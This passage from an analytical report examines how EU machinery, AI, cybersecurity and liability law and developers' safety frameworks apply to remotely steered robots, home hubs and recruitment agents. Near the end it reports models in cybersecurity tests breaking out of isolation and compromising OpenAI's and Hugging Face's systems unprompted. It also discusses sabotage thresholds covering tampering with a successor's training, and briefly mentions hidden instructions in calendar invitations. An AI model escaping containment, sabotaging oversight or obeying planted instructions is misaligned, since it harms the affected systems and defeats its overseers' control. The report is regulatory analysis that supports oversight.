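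The definition of a safety component is narrower still. The component must be designed or intended for a safety function, its maker must place it on the market independently, and its failure must endanger people. The product must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. But under the AI Act, a part can be a safety component merely because its failure would be dangerous.

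### Does a remote planning model escape?

A remote model that only plans the robot's movements falls outside both points because it has no safety function. It fails the definition of a safety component for a second reason if the robot can't work without it and no ordinary component could replace it.

The planning model would fall outside both points even if it were installed on the robot, because it would still only plan. Its location starts to matter when it also protects people. The table shows the possibilities on a literal reading, assuming that the model counts as self-evolving.

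| What the remote model does | How it is sold | Point 5 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans movements | Either way | No | No |
| Detects people and stops the robot | Separately | Yes | No |
| Detects people and stops the robot | With the robot | No | Only if a remote system can be "embedded" |
| Plans movements and detects people | Separately | Only if an ordinary component could replace it | No |
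| Plans movements and detects people | With the robot | No | Only if a remote system can be "embedded" |

An engineer would normally call a system embedded if it runs on a computer inside the machine. By that definition, a manufacturer could avoid compulsory assessment by moving its person detector from the robot to a data centre, even though the move makes the detector less dependable. A court might well reject that reading. Points 5 and 6 seem to be a pair, with point 5 covering safety systems sold separately and point 6 covering those that come with the machine, so "embedded" may just mean that the system is part of the product as sold. The regulation doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

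A separately sold model that both plans and protects may fall under neither point. Point 6 doesn't cover models sold separately, and point 5 may not cover a model that the robot needs in order to function. The exception for ordinary components probably brings the model under point 5 in most cases, since another planning model without the protective part could usually run the same robot. A manufacturer that had built its robot around one particular model could argue that the exception doesn't apply. It could also argue that access to a model over a network isn't a component placed on the market.

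### Must the model keep learning?

Both points apply only to "self-evolving" behaviour, which the regulation doesn't define. Most AI models stop learning before anyone installs them.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such frozen models count as "self-evolving" because their behaviour evolved during training and is hard to predict afterwards. On this view, nearly every safety system that uses machine learning needs a notified body. Intertek would gain from this reading because it sells assurance services for AI and machinery. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats "self-evolving" as self-learning and worries about a robot whose learning takes it beyond the limits of its original risk assessment. That fits a narrower reading, in which the behaviour has to change after release.

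The wording favours the narrower reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and refers to a machine's "learning phase". Both suggest change after the sale. The best argument for Intertek's reading is that a recital quoted by Mahler justifies the stricter rules by data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen model can have.

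The distinction is hard to apply to remote models. Suppose a company retrains its person detector every week on images from the forty robots in the warehouse and automatically deploys each new version. Each version is frozen, but the robots' behaviour still changes with their experience, so the system as a whole is arguably self-evolving. That label is harder to justify if engineers replace the model once a year after testing.

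An official guide to the Machinery Regulation may soon answer this question, though it won't be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026, but that the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval in October.

### The warehouse robot's class

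The warehouse robot's remote model chooses boxes and routes, but the speed cap and the bumper provide the protection, and neither uses machine learning. The robot is therefore outside Part A, however a court reads "embedded" or "self-evolving". If the manufacturer bought the bumper from a supplier, the bumper may belong in Part B, which includes devices that detect people, but that wouldn't put the robot in Part B.

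The robot therefore needs no third-party assessment, and the AI system that steers it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act's product route. The system fails only the second condition, since it is probably still a safety component in the Act's sense. *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), written because machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland, also generally places machinery not listed in Annex I outside the high-risk definition. The department expects relatively few machines to meet that definition at present.

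If the manufacturer adds an onboard camera system that uses machine learning to recognise people and continues to learn in use, point 6 then applies, but "in respect only of those systems". The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confirm that the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole machine. It would examine the camera system but not the model that decides where the arm goes.

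The robot would now need third-party assessment in one respect. A strict authority could say that this meets the AI Act's second condition for the whole robot, and so makes the remote planning model high-risk too. The manufacturer could reply that the planning model itself still needs no third-party assessment. The manufacturer's reading seems better, because otherwise adding a safety device would impose new duties on an unrelated part of the robot.

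The European Commission can add categories to Annex I, but must consider how severe and likely the harm is and how many people it could affect. Uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks is one of the grounds for putting a dangerous category in Part A. A study of accident data is under way, but the Commission acknowledged in April 2026 that the data is mostly about workplaces. Manufacturers and member states wanted the study to establish whether the machine itself was at fault in each accident. For a remotely steered robot, that would also mean investigating a server that may belong to someone else.

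### Rules that apply without an outside assessor

A manufacturer that assesses its own robot must still meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Several of these requirements address remote steering better than the assessment categories do.

Under the regulation, connections to remote devices, errors in the control system's logic and reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders must not lead to a hazardous situation. If the manufacturer says that the remote model isn't part of the "control system", a term the regulation doesn't define, then the model is on a remote device and the rule on connections applies. Either way, the manufacturer has to keep the robot safe when the model gives a bad command. A local limit is the obvious way to do so, since nobody can promise that a vision-language-action model makes no mistakes. But if the state of the art doesn't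 allow a manufacturer to reach the objective, it has to come as close as possible.

The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. A design that let the remote model raise the robot's speed cap would probably breach this rule.

A lost connection must not cause a hazard either. The machine must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or become impossible to stop, and its protective devices must keep working or trigger a stop. When the warehouse robot loses its link, it has at most half a second of stored movements left. Its manufacturer must make sure the arm finishes or abandons those movements safely and keeps hold of the box.

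The robot is also "autonomous mobile machinery", even though its model is in a data centre. The European Union defines this as mobile machinery with a mode in which its essential safety functions work without the permanent interaction of an operator. An operator is a person, so a remote AI model doesn't count as one, however closely it controls the robot. The control system has to perform the safety functions "by itself", even when a remote supervisor orders an action. The machine also has to work inside a protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it.

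Under these rules, the warehouse robot needs detection devices because it shares the hall with people, and a bumper that reacts only on contact is probably not enough. Using the remote model to detect people would be risky legally as well as physically, because a robot that needed a data centre to do this could hardly be said to protect them by itself. The manufacturer would do better to fit a local scanner. These rules may therefore prevent many of the cases in which the meaning of "embedded" would matter.

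Where a human supervisor is relevant, the machine must not run unless the supervision function is active. The supervisor must be able to see where the machine is working, and may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. But Mahler notes that the regulation doesn't specify when human supervision is necessary or how to organise it. It also sets no limit on the number of robots per supervisor, and that ratio was the weak point when Waymo's cars all requested help at once.

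Under Annex III, a fleet can count as one machine. If an operator arranges and controls machines to work toward the same end "as an integral whole", the group is itself machinery, and the risk assessment has to cover how the machines interact. Forty robots that share one hall and one model arguably meet this test. Their manufacturer, or the company that combines them, would then have to consider whether the robots could block the exits together. Ten thousand home hubs wouldn't meet it, since each serves its own household.

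Some rules cover only software on the device. The machine must identify the safety-related software "installed on it" and collect evidence of changes to installed software. The remote model isn't installed on the robot, so the log could show no change even if a change to the model completely altered the robot's behaviour.

Another requirement also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", but it isn't limited to safety functions, so it could cover the planning model. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Mahler points out that users often define the tasks and the space, and change them from day to day. The requirement is even harder to apply to a robot that follows spoken requests, because each request can set a new task.

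### When a new model is a substantial modification

The Machinery Regulation recognises that a machine can change by "digital means". A change counts as a substantial modification, which makes whoever carries it out responsible as a manufacturer, only if it meets several conditions together:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
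- The machine therefore needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or else new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose the warehouse operator connects the robot to a new model that misjudges distances twice as often. This raises the risk, and the manufacturer may not have planned for it. But if the existing scanner, speed cap and bumper still keep people safe enough, the robot needs no new protection and the change isn't substantial. If the new model instead makes the robot carry boxes above head height, the robot may need a guard linked to its controls, and the change is probably substantial.

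This is sensible for safety devices, because a robot with sound local limits can tolerate a worse model. It works less well when the manufacturer replaces the model. A manufacturer that announces regular model updates in its original documents can say it planned them all, even if it couldn't have known how a model released two years later would behave. The risk assessment is supposed to cover foreseeable hazards, so a very vague plan shouldn't protect the manufacturer, but the definition doesn't state how specific a plan must be.

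### Cybersecurity law includes some remote processing

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers both the home hub and the recruiter's add-on. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover the hub, which has no moving parts of its own, or the add-on, which is only software. It also excludes most household appliances.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates any "product with digital elements", which it defines as a software or hardware product "and its remote data processing solutions". Remote data processing falls under this definition if the software was designed and developed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility, and if the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing.

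If the recruiter's add-on and the distant agent come from the same company, the agent is part of the product. The company has to consider both when it assesses cybersecurity risks and fixes vulnerabilities. Renting servers from a cloud company probably doesn't change this, because the test is whether the company is responsible for the software, regardless of who owns the computers.

The home hub is harder to classify because it uses another company's general-purpose language model. The hub clearly needs the model to interpret speech. But the hub's manufacturer didn't develop the model, and the model's developer built it for thousands of customers, so it is hard to say that the work was done under the manufacturer's responsibility. The Act's preamble also excludes cloud services designed and developed outside that responsibility. The language model is therefore probably not part of the product,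 but the program that sends residents' requests to it and turns its answers into commands probably is, if the manufacturer wrote it.

So the Act covers more than the device itself, but it may not cover the model that makes the decisions. The manufacturer still has to take care that components from other companies don't weaken its product's security. It could hardly assess the risk of a stranger unlocking the door through a calendar invitation without considering how the model processes invitations. The European Commission received more than 250 responses to its draft guidance on the Act in 2026, and in April it expected to publish the final version that summer. Like other Commission guidance, it can't change the definition.

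The Cyber Resilience Act also has its own product classes. It lists smart door locks and general-purpose voice assistants for the home as "important" products, whose manufacturers can avoid outside assessment only by following recognised standards or a certification scheme. The home hub may well be in this class, depending on its core function. EU law would then treat the hub as important for cybersecurity but not as high-risk for AI. These results are compatible because the Cyber Resilience Act addresses attacks and vulnerabilities. A model that unlocks the door because it confuses two residents' voices may perform poorly without having a security flaw.

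### Liability can reach the model

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, has the widest definition of the three laws. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Claimants must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them.

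Software is a product under the directive, whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, according to the preamble. The directive also treats a "related service" as a component of the product. This is a digital service connected to a product so that the product could not perform one or more of its functions without it. The preamble's examples include a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge and a voice assistant that controls products.

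This wording suits remotely steered devices much better than "embedded systems" does. If a defective remote model makes the warehouse robot hit a visitor, the visitor can claim against the robot's manufacturer, provided that the manufacturer supplied the model or agreed to its connection. The visitor can also claim against the model's maker. Whether the robot's manufacturer built the model or bought it makes no difference to the visitor's claim, though it does matter under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the warehouse operator connected a different model without the manufacturer's agreement, the visitor has a much weaker claim against the manufacturer but can still claim against the model's maker.

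The directive also covers replaced models. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from a related service, a software update or the lack of a safety update, and that cause was within its control. A home hub that was safe when the family bought it can therefore become defective because of a change in the data centre. Courts also consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when they judge whether it is defective.

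Proof may still be difficult, because the evidence is on servers that the injured person can't inspect. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Ståhl and Romani's forklift driver, or the colleague the forklift hit, might get the records this way. Mahler foresaw a conflict, since the Machinery Regulation reserves its records for the authorities while other laws may require companies to disclose them. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or its link to the harm, as long as the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

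The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work. A resident who falls ill in a freezing bedroom could claim, but the owner of crushed stock in the warehouse could not. An applicant whom the recruiter's agent unfairly ranked last couldn't claim either, because discrimination and purely financial loss don't by themselves create liability under the directive. It is less clear whether a resident could claim if the hub let in a burglar, since theft isn't obviously "damage" to property.

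Liability doesn't require anyone to examine a model before it is used, so it protects people mainly by giving companies a reason to be careful. The new directive strengthens that reason when a fleet of devices shares a defect. The old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million European currency units (the euro's predecessor). The new one doesn't allow such a cap, so a company whose model fails in 10,000 homes on the same night can face claims from all of them with no cap on the total.

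## What do EU rules demand of the company that supplies the remote model?

Liability law makes the supplier of a remote model pay after its model has harmed someone. The AI Act also gives the supplier duties before any harm occurs, through a tier for models that is separate from the high-risk class for systems. This tier depends partly on how much computing power the supplier used to train the model, which gives some basis to the complaint that regulators rate AI by its hardware. However, the amount of computing power used in training does not indicate what hardware the endpoint has.

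### A separate tier for models

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and work inside many different systems. Its supplier generally has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The higher tier of obligations covers models with "systemic risk". Such risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also has significant effects on the EU market or the public and can spread at scale through the products that use the model.

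The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows that this threshold was still in force after the July 2026 amendments, although the Commission can change it. A supplier whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

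At a billion operations a second, the home hub's processor would need more than 300 million years to do that much arithmetic. The supplier does it in a data centre before anyone connects a device to the model, so fitting the hub with a processor a thousand times faster would not change the model's tier.

Many of the models that steer robots probably fall below the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. By this rule, a model the size of π0, which its developers say has 3.3 billion parameters, would need about 500 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers normally use for small models. If the warehouse robot's model resembles π0, it is almost certainly below the threshold, even though it steers forty machines among people. The warehouse model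 may not even count as general-purpose. Qwen3 8B, which broke the safety rules 156 times in the test with the G1 robot, would need about 200 trillion tokens. The threshold is meant for the most advanced models, so it isn't designed to cover weaker ones, which can be more dangerous when put in charge of a robot.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models worry, by contrast, that the tier will become too broad. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. But they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures of capability.

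The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission confirms in a short guide, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that autonomy or tool use can determine whether a model is designated. Autonomy therefore counts for more here than in the high-risk class. But the annex refers to the model's autonomy, so an approval button on one customer's device would probably make no difference.

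Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, systemic risk also increases with a model's reach. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and lists the number of registered end-users as another criterion. Neither number measures how many devices the model controls, because the hub's manufacturer is one business user whether it sells ten hubs or 10,000, and residents probably register with the manufacturer, not with the model's supplier.

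### What the Code of Practice asks about use

Suppliers in this tier must notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft and attack. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list was shorter than in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported some 26 companies. It did not include Meta or Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that they comply.

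The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) restricts its safety chapter to models "and not AI systems". However, it asks suppliers to consider the system architecture, other software and computing power that a model will foreseeably have in use. Suppliers must test a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, for example through tools and permissions). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that these tests should include the model working with tools. Suppliers must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how they assume customers will build the model into their systems.

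A supplier that advertises its model for controlling robots could therefore hardly ignore robots in its assessment. But it would assess robots in general, without knowing whether a particular customer's robot arm has a speed cap. After release, a supplier must monitor its model in any AI systems that it provides or uses itself. For other companies' systems, Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as user feedback, incident forms and records of broken usage rules, but they don't require the supplier to monitor each system.

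The chapter also requires suppliers to assess four kinds of risk in every case, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppliers must look for other systemic risks too. A robot breaking one visitor's arm would not qualify, but a fault that unlocked 10,000 front doors at once might, because it would spread at scale. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation can fool weaker models as well, the supplier could argue that this risk is not systemic.

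Suppliers then set their own risk tiers, which the Code requires them to define by the model's capabilities. They may also include the model's propensities or estimates of risk. A tier based only on capabilities ignores the endpoint, which is a weakness in any risk score.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Once someone builds a system around the model, the AI Act has to settle who answers for the result. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which a company can take over a provider's duties for a system that another company made:

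- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If a recruitment agency uses an ordinary AI office assistant to rank applicants, it changes the assistant's purpose and takes on these duties. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must help the agency comply. Since July 2026, the article has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing.

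The original provider does not have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to an original provider that never wanted such customers, and it gives the agency a good reason to choose another product. But if the agency uses the system anyway, the applicants bear part of the risk.

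These handover rules apply to AI systems, and a model alone is not a system. A firm that rents a model and builds its own product around it is the provider from the start, so no earlier provider has to hand anything over. The firm has to rely on two other rules instead.

Whether or not the product is high-risk, the supplier of a general-purpose model must give companies that integrate it the information listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, including the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, its training data and how it can interact with outside hardware or software. Under Article 53, this information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But the annex doesn't require error rates for any particular job, such as judging distances or comparing CVs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*,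 signatories of the Code keep their documentation for at least ten years and provide it on request.

The other rule, in Article 25(4), applies only to high-risk systems. The provider and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendments added AI models by name to the list of supplies the rule covers. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

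The wording of the law suggests that a supplier cannot escape this duty by excluding high-risk uses. Legislators amended both paragraphs in July 2026, and only the one about handovers has an exception for exclusions. Schnurr (2026), writing before the amendments in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that suppliers should be able to escape the duty this way, because duties meant for high-risk systems could otherwise spread through the whole market for digital services. He would not accept an exclusion from a supplier that markets its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepts them, which is a reasonable safeguard. His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, and companies like these might benefit from a narrower duty.

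Article 25 would not directly help the warehouse robot's manufacturer even if the robot's AI were high-risk, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves that article out of the provisions that apply directly to machinery. The manufacturer could demand help from the model's supplier only if a contract, or the Commission's future rules under machinery law, gave it that right.

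### Who knows what about the recruitment add-on

Suppose a firm with eight employees makes the recruiter's browser add-on and the remote agent behind it. The agent runs on a large supplier's language model, which the firm rents through a cloud company. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the law then regulates the model and the agent separately, with the supplier responsible for the model and the firm responsible for the agent. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is its deployer.

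Training the model further on past hiring decisions would make the firm the provider of a new model only if it changed the original significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether the extra training takes more than a third of the original compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than eight people could afford.

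The table shows what each company would probably know if none of them made special arrangements.

| Information | Model supplier | Add-on's maker | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test results for the model | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Planned changes to the model | Yes | Only if told | Only if told |
| That the model ranks applicants | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| What the add-on can write to the database | No | Yes | Yes |
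| Who was interviewed and hired | No | Only if told | Yes |
| Number of add-ons installed | No | Yes | No |
| Number of endpoints using the model, across all products | Probably not | No | No |

A written agreement could give the add-on's maker better test results and advance notice of changes. Schnurr suggests that the more a component influences a system's risks, the more information its user may request. The firm has a strong claim by that measure, since the model produces the ranking. But the Act doesn't fix the agreement's detailed terms, and a firm of eight has little bargaining power against a supplier with thousands of customers. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms.

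The firm may have no contract with the model's supplier, because the cloud company is between them. Schnurr points out that a company can't make an agreement with one it can't identify or has no dealings with. He proposes that each company in the chain obtain information from its own supplier and pass it on. This seems more workable than requiring a separate agreement with every company. But, as he acknowledges, Article 25 mostly doesn't cover exchanges further up the chain, so the model's supplier might owe help only under its contract with the cloud company.

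Information about use is even less likely to reach the model's supplier. Neither Article 25 nor Annex XII requires an add-on's maker to report how many copies it has installed. The supplier can count accounts and requests, but one account might serve a single computer or 10,000. Suppose 300 employers use five competing add-ons that all run on the same model, and the model undervalues applicants who have taken time off to raise children. Those applicants could rank low at all 300 employers. Each employer would see only its own vacancies, and each maker only its own product, so the pattern might go unnoticed.

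### Do the supply-chain duties connect the two tiers?

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act regulates models and systems separately, while many of an agent's risks come from how a model, its tools and its surroundings work together. The model's supplier can't fully foresee those risks, and the companies that know the surroundings usually have less technical expertise. Supervision is also divided, with national authorities generally enforcing the rules for high-risk systems and the AI Office those for models, although the AI Office takes over if one company makes both the model and the system. CERRE (2025), the think tank that also published Schnurr's paper, accepts that making one company primarily responsible is useful before release. It argues that rigid roles become counterproductive afterwards because unforeseen harms may involve several companies.

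The best reply is that Article 25 is meant to connect the two tiers. The rules for high-risk systems apply to the finished product, including the model inside it, so the product's provider has to assess the two together, and the written agreement is meant to give the provider the information it lacks. The division of labour also has advantages. Gardhouse and colleagues concede that some safeguards, such as preventing a model from revealing sensitive training data, work better if the supplier builds them in once than if every customer adds its own. They consider the amended duty to help new providers a partial solution.

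This reply works only if the finished system is high-risk. The table shows how it applies to the three constructed cases, assuming large language models run the hub and the add-on.

| Deployment | Model in the systemic-risk tier? | High-risk system? | Written agreement required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's add-on | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Home hub | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
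| Warehouse robot | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The criticism is too strong for the add-on, because from 2 December 2027 its maker will have to assess the agent and the model together, and the model's supplier will have to agree to help. How well this works will depend on what the agreements contain. In a 2025 document published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission said it was preparing guidelines on these supply-chain responsibilities.

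The criticism is right about the home hub. The model's supplier assesses whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the hub's manufacturer has no duty under the high-risk rules to test how reliably the model decides when to open a door. Both companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act without anyone examining the model and the hub together. The manufacturers of the hub and the robot still have to assess their products under other safety laws, but Article 25 gives them no right to the model supplier's help with those assessments.

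## What do AI developers' own safety and usage policies rate?

A developer could test its model together with the devices it steers even where EU law doesn't require this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for severe risks from their models, and separate rules for customers. The frameworks rate a model mainly by whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The customer rules cover more ordinary harm but leave most of the prevention to whoever builds or runs the product.

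### Three frameworks for severe risk

The table compares the frameworks. None of them depends on the endpoint's computing power or on how often a user approves the model's actions.

| Company | Capabilities that trigger safeguards | What counts as deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage in high-stakes settings, automated research | Public release, and use inside the company |
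| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Release to outsiders, and internal use of major agents |
| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, evading human control | Release to anyone outside Google, or to its own employees |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Its thresholds mention robotics only as a field of research, alongside energy and weapons development, in which very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic currently tests that threshold only for research on AI itself.

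GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It has committed to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones.

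OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still using it in September to classify its model Astra.

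OpenAI also has a second, newer document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to OpenAI, this document depends on legal thresholds for computing power, unlike the Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. In two areas, lower "tracked" levels cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches none of these levels counts as an acceptable risk under the framework. Google leaves other risks to its wider safety practices, so a model that regularly drove a robot into people could still count as an acceptable risk.

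For all three companies, deployment means making a model available to a group of people. A customer who connects an available model to a forklift has not deployed it in this sense, so the connection by itself doesn't start a new assessment.

### How tools and access affect the rating

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage comes closest to rating a whole deployment. It depends on how heavily people rely on an AI system, what sensitive assets the system can reach, and whether it can pursue goals and deceive people. The same model could therefore cross the threshold in one setting but not in another. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers customers' use separately and rates catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour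 as less likely there than in the company's internal use. A model controlling forty warehouse robots would not cross this threshold, because even thorough sabotage in the hall would not make a global catastrophe more likely.

The other two companies take tools into account mainly when they test a model. Google DeepMind gives a model supporting software and extra computing time to estimate what people are likely to build with it. OpenAI's definition of Critical is similar. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This statement doesn't describe what one customer's copy can reach.

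These companies rate a model by the most dangerous set of tools that someone might give it. This resembles the worst-case endpoint score, with the roles of the model and the device swapped. It is a sensible precaution for cyberattacks, since a customer can add tools within minutes. It works less well for robots because the tests cover a few kinds of severe harm, which don't include injuries such as a crushed foot.

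How a model is deployed can still affect which safeguards Google DeepMind considers sufficient. It may judge a small, private release less risky than a public one, and it can restrict what a model can reach. A new version of a model needs another full assessment only if it has materially new or better capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgement, so a version that is just more careless around people would not need one.

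A 2026 incident showed that a model can do damage before its developer releases it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, broke out of their isolation controls. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened isolation, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of one type, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

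On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one of them can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI didn't design this for customers' machines, but a developer's off switch can't replace a local limit, because the warehouse robot would carry out 70 action chunks in 35 seconds, while its bumper cuts the power on contact.

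### What the rules for customers cover

Anthropic addresses less-than-catastrophic harm largely through its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Usage policies are part of the contract with the customer, and they classify uses rather than models. All three companies revise these policies from time to time, so their content depends on the date of the version.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, critical infrastructure, medicine and "product safety components". Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 has a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights in areas such as employment and housing. Anthropic's Usage Policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review the model's output in areas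 such as law, healthcare and hiring, and requires the customer to disclose the use of AI. Both requirements apply to consumer services but not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic also forbids using its models to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids.

These lists resemble the AI Act's Annex III, but they treat human review differently. The Act classifies a system for ranking job applicants as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI's and Google's policies permit that use only if a recruiter is involved. A customer can therefore comply with those policies by adding a review step that catches very little, like the approvals in Anthropic's experiment.

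OpenAI's rule on product safety components might restrict many remotely steered machines. If the company uses the term as the AI Act does, it probably covers the model that steers the warehouse robot. No person can review two action chunks a second, so the policy would then seem to forbid the robot. OpenAI could reply that choosing a path around a shelf isn't a "high-stakes decision", or that a supervisor who approves the day's plan provides enough review. The policy's wording doesn't settle whether either reply is right. On a narrower reading, the rule covers only parts meant to protect people, such as a person detector.

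The same lists of forbidden uses apply to agents, and the customer remains responsible for what it asks the agent to do. Google (2026) names robotics and agents among the new forms of AI whose risks it studies. But the lists mostly classify uses by subject, such as hiring or medicine, and the strength of a device's motor doesn't determine whether a use is listed.

The customer's duties therefore include arranging the human review, telling people about the AI and keeping to the permitted uses. In its October 2026 proposal, OpenAI suggests that governments divide responsibility for cybersecurity in much the same way, requiring developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Under that rule, the warehouse robot's manufacturer or operator would be responsible for protecting the speed cap, because the model's developer doesn't control it.

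### Gemini Robotics, a model made for robots

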